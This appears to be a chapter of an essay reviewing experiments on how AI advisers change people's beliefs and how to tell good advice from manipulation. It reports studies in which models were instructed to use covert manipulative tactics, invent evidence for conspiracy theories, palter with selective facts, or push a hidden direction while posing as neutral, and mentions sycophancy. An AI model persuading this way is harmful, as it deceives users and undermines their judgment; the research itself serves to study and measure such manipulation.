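Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drops did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45% of people later described the speaker in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

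The researchers conclude that the AI persuades people because of its messages, not because it is an AI. That is probably right for these conversations, but equal shifts under two labels don't rule out deference. People might have deferred to the expert for her knowledge and to the AI for its supposed neutrality, to about the same degree. *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation by Wolff (2026), also found that advice from an AI and from a human had comparable effects, in four studies of moral dilemmas. Wolff instead interprets this as a sign that people use advice as a shortcut to save effort, but people who were weighing the reasons would also respond equally to the same reasons from either source.

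*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the label did matter. Participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's starting view, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

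Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. Arguing makes them think of further reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue are easier to move. Three variations support this. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it could be persuaded, and when they aimed to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when they got a message they couldn't answer.

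The one-way result counts against deference. If people had changed their views more because they trusted an AI's judgment over a stranger's, the AI label should have made one-way messages more persuasive too. But people who listen without arguing aren't necessarily convinced by good reasons. They may be giving the other side a fair hearing, or they may be letting a weak argument through.

### Can the two results be reconciled?

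Boissin and colleagues' results mostly fit Tomaino's account, in which the label affects persuasion by changing how much people argue. If that account is right, the label should make no difference to persuasion when people argue equally under both labels. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people used words that connect arguments, although those who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary. Their comparison was with an expert, who may seem about as hard to persuade as an AI, whereas Tomaino's participants compared the AI with someone like themselves. The subjects also differed, since most people can defend morning exercise from experience but few can answer a detailed rebuttal about the Kennedy assassination. Tomaino's account also fits the first laptop experiment, where participants couldn't reply to the advice and the label made no significant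 difference.

A newer experiment fits Tomaino's account less well. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who had negative views of the vaccine. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by 7 points out of 100 when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is a medical expert, so on Tomaino's account people should have argued more with them and moved less. Neither group reported significantly more arguing than the other, but participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

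Some of the human label's lead may come from the study's design. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but made no matching exclusion in the AI group. If sceptical people are also harder to persuade, this made the human label look more effective. It probably doesn't explain the whole lead of nearly 6 points, though. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, likewise reports that people changed their beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert, but not when they knew it was ChatGPT.

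People's opinion of an AI adviser probably matters more than the fact that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points (28% less) among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. These people also wrote and argued more, which fits Tomaino's account.

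Telling people that advice comes from an AI can make it more persuasive, less persuasive or make no difference, depending on whom they compare the AI with and how much they trust it on the subject. An experiment could test this by labelling advice as coming from an AI, an expert or another participant, on both a matter of taste and a matter of fact.

### What can these methods show about one person?

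These group averages can't show whether the label or the reasons affected Ana. An average may also stay the same because people reacted in opposite ways. For example, some people may have found the reasons for selling the laptop convincing, while others found them greedy.

Researchers could give Ana many dilemmas and include reasons in a random half of them. But the third laptop experiment implies that individual changes had an SD of about 22 points. If Ana's changes vary that much from one dilemma to the next, then with 40 dilemmas the difference between her two averages has a margin of error of

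1.96 × 22 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 14 points,

which is more than the whole effect of the advice. A precise answer would also describe only her general habit. It wouldn't reveal why she changed her mind about the laptop. Varying the adviser's record is even less suited to one person, because once she has seen the dance sessions she can't forget them.

Asking Ana to explain her new view does address the change itself, but a good explanation isn't proof that reasons persuaded her. Experiments on choice blindness found that people can argue fluently for answers they never gave. A poor explanation isn't proof of deference either, since people often struggle to explain views they reached alone.

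Researchers learn more from a new case if they choose it to remove one support for Ana's view. Suppose she now thinks the laptop should go to the online buyer, and a researcher says the buyer has cut the offer to $205. If the extra money convinced her, she should move back toward favoring the uncle. The researcher could instead reveal that the adviser chose its side by tossing a coin. If that moves her back, she was probably relying on the adviser's word, although she might also be trying to look sensible. Some movement in any single answer could also be chance.

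If neither change alters her view, she may be repeating herself to seem consistent, or she may have thought of other reasons since. The reasons and the adviser's word may also each have been enough to change her mind, so that she would have reached the same view with only one of them.

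## How can good advice be told from steering?

Suppose an AI shows Ana the city's own estimate that the congestion charge would cost more to run than it raises, and her rating falls from 60 to 30. Another AI tells Ben that a survey found shopkeepers delighted, though no such survey took place, and his rating rises from 40 to 43. Ana's rating changed ten times as much, but only the second AI was steering. Steering means moving people toward a view by methods that don't depend on the view's merits, or that people would reject if they saw them.

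In real experiments too, an adviser's methods may not predict how much it shifts people's views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had a covert goal but was not told to use such tactics and was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

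In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained a tactic such as stoking fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the difference between them was not significant. Manipulative instructions did make the model more effective on some measures in the investment and supplement conversations, where the researchers had not counted the tactics.

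Policy conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it vilified other people were more likely to. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups. On one view manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, on another it tricks her, and on a third it pressures her without coercing her.

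Each view has trouble with some cases. If manipulation is influence that people don't notice, then nagging and peer pressure don't count, because people notice them. If it is any influence that doesn't work through reasons, then dressing well for an interview counts. The view that manipulation is trickery covers more than lies, since a person can also trick someone into a misplaced emotion or into dwelling on something unimportant, but it leaves out nagging. Noggle's own "Mistake Account" tries to unite trickery and pressure by treating manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. The manipulator either gives her a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or wears her down until she acts against her better judgment.

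An AI adviser also raises the question of whether manipulation requires bad intentions. On some accounts, manipulators must believe the reasons they offer are bad, which is hard to establish for a language model. On Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator only has to disregard whether its method shows people real reasons. Some advisers in the *Levers* experiments sent whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive. These advisers seem to fit Klenk's description, even when the reply happened to be true.

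In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define types of output, which avoids the question of intentions. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits their biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The researchers list flattery, false claims of expertise and cherry-picking among the mechanisms.

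They also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone might use good reasons to persuade a babysitter to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The outcome is harmful even though the process was fine. Manipulation, on their account, wrongs a person even if she ends up better off.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation, so a single verdict on the whole conversation would leave out one or the other.

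Researchers can start measuring before they agree on what separates good advice from steering. They can check whether people ended up closer to the truth, whether the adviser could have moved them just as far the other way, whether a process those people trust would have had a similar effect, and whether people keep their new view after learning how they came to hold it.

### Did people end up closer to the truth?

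On a factual question, the improvement in someone's belief is

gain in accuracy = distance from the truth before − distance from the truth after.

Suppose Ana thinks a charge like the proposed one cut traffic elsewhere by 5%, when the true figure is 20%. An adviser that moves her to 18% reduces her error from 15 points to 2, a gain of 13. One that moves her to 35% changes her belief more than twice as much, but her error is still 15 points, so the gain is zero. As with any other shift, researchers should subtract the average gain in a control group.

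Quizzes make this easy to measure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered ten questions while a human or an AI argued for either the correct answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they promoted. The quiz scores show how much each kind of persuader helped or harmed accuracy. The trials that compared AI with web search also measured accuracy, in their case on political knowledge.

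Accuracy is the least disputed of the four standards, but it concerns only where people end up. If an adviser invented a study that happened to report the correct figure, a 20% cut, Ana's belief would become perfectly accurate. The philosopher Massimo Renzo would still count some cases like this as manipulation, because he holds that a manipulator may lead someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Ana could also learn the correct figure for traffic but never hear what the charge would cost poorer drivers, so her view of the charge would rest on incomplete evidence.

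### Could the adviser have moved people the other way?

LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* credits the writer Scott Alexander with the idea behind the second standard. Alexander argued that logical debate, unlike violence or rhetoric, works better for the side that is right, at least in ideal conditions. If an adviser can argue people into a falsehood as easily as out of one, its power to persuade them doesn't depend on whether its claims are true.

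Costello and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (January 2026, revised July 2026). In its four experiments, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

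| Model | Rule about evidence | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | May invent it | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o | May invent it | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | 20.9 | 18.5 |

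When the models could invent evidence, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories stronger than those against them, and judged the two sides about equally biased.

The study had no group without persuasion, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated chat. But if belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the true effects in the first row would be 15.6 points for promoting theories and 10.1 for refuting them, and the AI would have been clearly better at promoting. An equal rise would mean that it was better at refuting.

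Some results suggest that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this difference, though. A person can rise by 40 points only if she starts at 60 or below, and fall by 40 only if she starts at 40 or above. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than a large rise.

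The fourth experiment also asked people, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. No model that argued for the theories raised the proportion of supportive posts by more than 8.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

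### What did the truth rule change?

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. Conversations in favor of the theories then raised belief by about three-fifths less, while conversations against them lowered belief roughly as much as before.

The rule that the model argue honestly reduced its persuasion for the theory in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did comply, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64% of the 11.9-point increase without the rule. Across all conversations with the rule, the increase was 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to comply. But by a rough calculation, weaker persuasion in the conversations where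 it complied accounts for 4.3 points of the 7.3-point reduction, so having to argue honestly mattered at least as much.

When the researchers compared similar conversations in which the model complied or would have complied, arguing for a theory had 3.1 points less effect than arguing against it. This truth advantage is small and uncertain, with an interval that barely excludes zero.

An adviser can also mislead with accurate statements. Belief in the theories rose by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments. The model could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them, a practice known as paltering. Fact-checkers who assess one claim at a time would find little to correct.

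### What does symmetry prove?

Equal effects in both directions show that listeners couldn't reliably tell a good case from an invented one during the conversation, but they don't show that every conversation was steering. A teacher who explains the correct answer isn't misleading her class just because she could have argued the other side.

Unequal effects don't prove honesty either. When instructed to raise belief in the theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 points, because it argued for them in only about a fifth of conversations. This protected people from false beliefs, but the difference came from the model's refusal to argue one side, not from the listeners' judgment. A model that refused to criticise the government would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o's unequal effects in the voice study on feminism could also have come from the model's own bias. Symmetry is therefore most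 informative when the model argues equally hard for both sides and follows the same rules about evidence.

### Would a trusted process have had a similar effect?

Deliberative polls offer a standard that doesn't require researchers to know the right answer. In this method, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced reading and discussion. The participants also question experts who disagree with one another. People who accept this process as fair can use the resulting changes of opinion as a benchmark, even if they disagree about which changes they wanted.

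Luke Hewitt and two co-authors built *DeliberationBench* from 65 proposals in four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

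For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations (p = .02 for the general political questions and .01 for those about chatbots). The researchers found no such link among people who had chatted about travel, so it is unlikely to result from answering the questions twice or merely talking to a chatbot. The effects of the six models did not differ reliably.

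On the general political questions, individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the 0–10 scale, regardless of direction, so part of that figure is noise.

The match in direction is encouraging, but a correlation can miss a consistent slant. In this invented example, the two sets of changes correlate perfectly.

| Proposal | Change in the deliberative poll | Change after talking to the AI |
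| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 |
| C | +1 | +2 |

The AI leaves every proposal one point more popular than deliberation did. Researchers could detect this by also reporting the average gap between the two columns. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which uses deliberative polls to test how well AI models can imitate human participants, makes a related distinction between models that move in the wrong direction and models that move too far in the right direction.

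Similar changes can have different causes. Citizens in a poll may come to support a tax because an opponent's objection turned out to be weak, while chatbot users may come to support it because the model sounded confident. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The conversations also began with a suggested message asking the model to be a discussion partner and help the person explore her own views. A user who just asks whether a wealth tax is a good idea may get a different kind of answer.

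### Where the chatbots and the polls parted

The polls brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. On the general political questions, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations. The difference between the AI conversations and the travel chats was not quite statistically significant (p = .07), so the AI conversations may not have caused that rise. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03).

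Hewitt and his co-authors suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot that agrees with each user may leave people as far apart as before. But a poll also puts people in a room with fellow citizens who disagree with them, which even a chatbot that never flattered anyone couldn't fully reproduce. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people discuss the same proposals with a deliberately unsycophantic model, or in groups that include opponents.

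The researchers name four limits of their standard. No process is free of bias, because experts still choose what goes into the reading material. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and many other issues. An AI might also sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for example by supplying a fact the organisers missed, and the benchmark would wrongly penalise it.

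The last limit is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the score as a target. The researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls, but to investigate large differences one at a time, especially any that benefit the company that made the model.

### Would people keep the view if they knew how it came about?

Under the fourth standard, the advised person judges whether the advice was good or was steering. If Ben learned that the survey of shopkeepers was invented, he would probably drop his new rating. Ana could read a full account of how the adviser found the city's estimate and see no reason to change her rating.

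A researcher would have to disclose what the adviser did as well as its goal. Orchinik and Rand's more specific warning named the side the AI would take, but people read it before the conversation, so they couldn't learn from it which arguments were misleading. The experiment on sponsored books came closer to an endorsement test by revealing the hidden incentive and letting people choose again.

The chatbot in the Hong Kong study of moral judgments would make a good test case. Teng and colleagues instructed it to act as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and to push each rating in a set direction without revealing that direction. They also told it to make the final rating more justified and more reflective. A participant who had become stricter might later agree that the harms the chatbot raised were relevant. But she might reconsider if she learned that it would have argued for leniency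 had her first rating been higher. Teng and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the cases again with that information.

The conspiracy experiments did include a disclosure. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but they kept their new doubts.

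That is the pattern one would hope for, but the correction did more than reveal how people came to their view. If it had only cancelled the deception, belief should have returned to roughly where it started. Belief fell below that level, which suggests that the second AI also persuaded people. A cleaner test would be to tell some people only which claims were false, and give others new arguments against the theory without mentioning the deception.

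### When the adviser has changed the judge

A deeper problem with endorsement is that an adviser can change the standard a person uses to judge its advice. Suppose an adviser first convinces Ana that only a policy's total benefits matter, not who pays for them. It then argues for the congestion charge and leaves out the cost to poorer drivers. When a researcher shows her the omission, she replies that nothing important was missing, which is correct by the standard she now holds.

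The researcher could ask whether Ana endorses that standard. But she would answer using her views about what makes a good standard, and the adviser may have influenced those too. Each check relies on another judgment that also needs checking, so the researcher never reaches one that is certain to be free of the adviser's influence. Philosophers debating free will discuss an extreme case in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. That person's endorsement would show only that the reprogramming had worked.

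Researchers can limit the problem by asking Ana before the conversation which tactics and omissions she would object to, and then judging the adviser by her answers. But this method would count some real improvements as steering. If a good argument convinced Ana that her standard was too narrow, researchers would be wrong to keep using it.

Researchers could also show the conversation to people randomly chosen not to talk to the adviser. If those people object to an omission much more often than the advised group does, the adviser has probably changed how the advised group judges that omission. This method can detect a shift only in groups, not individuals, and it doesn't show which group's standard is better.

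### What if nobody agrees on the answer?

People disagree about how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a human's, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Suppose Ana thinks a pig's pain hardly matters, and an adviser persuades her that it matters half as much as the same pain in a person.

We can no longer judge the conclusion by its accuracy, but we can still check the facts behind it, such as how many pigs farmers keep indoors or how pigs react to injury. Checking these facts is useful, but an adviser could still steer someone without saying anything false by describing only the worst farms.

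Symmetry is harder to interpret when the question is how much animals matter. If an adviser could persuade people equally well that animals matter more or that they matter less, there may be serious arguments on both sides. If it were more persuasive in one direction, that side might have the better case, or people might welcome its conclusion, as people who eat meat might be glad to hear that pigs matter less. Researchers could instead compare how persuasive the adviser is with serious arguments and with ones that both sides reject, such as that a pig's pain matters less if the pig is brown. If it were equally persuasive with both, its persuasiveness would not depend on the quality of its reasons.

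A deliberative poll could still show how citizens' views change after balanced reading and discussion. But such polls appeal partly because they bring together people with competing interests, and pigs can't take part. Careful discussion can also leave a shared prejudice untouched. Free citizens of a slave-owning society might have deliberated at length and still approved of slavery. If an AI moved people away from a poll's result, it could be steering them or correcting a moral mistake, and using the poll as a benchmark wouldn't show which.

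Endorsement is the most usable of the four here because it doesn't need an agreed answer. The regress also matters most for endorsement, because a change in how much Ana thinks suffering matters is a change in the standards she judges by.

Researchers can also examine the adviser's methods directly, but even that is not fully neutral. Noggle's encyclopedia entry suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously wrong. Suppose the adviser shows Ana a film from a slaughterhouse. Her distress is a fitting response to the facts if a pig's pain matters a great deal, but the film exploits her squeamishness if that pain matters very little. So whether the film steers her depends partly on the moral question in dispute. Researchers can still count fake statistics and invented experts without first deciding how much pigs matter, because those are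 faults whichever side is right.
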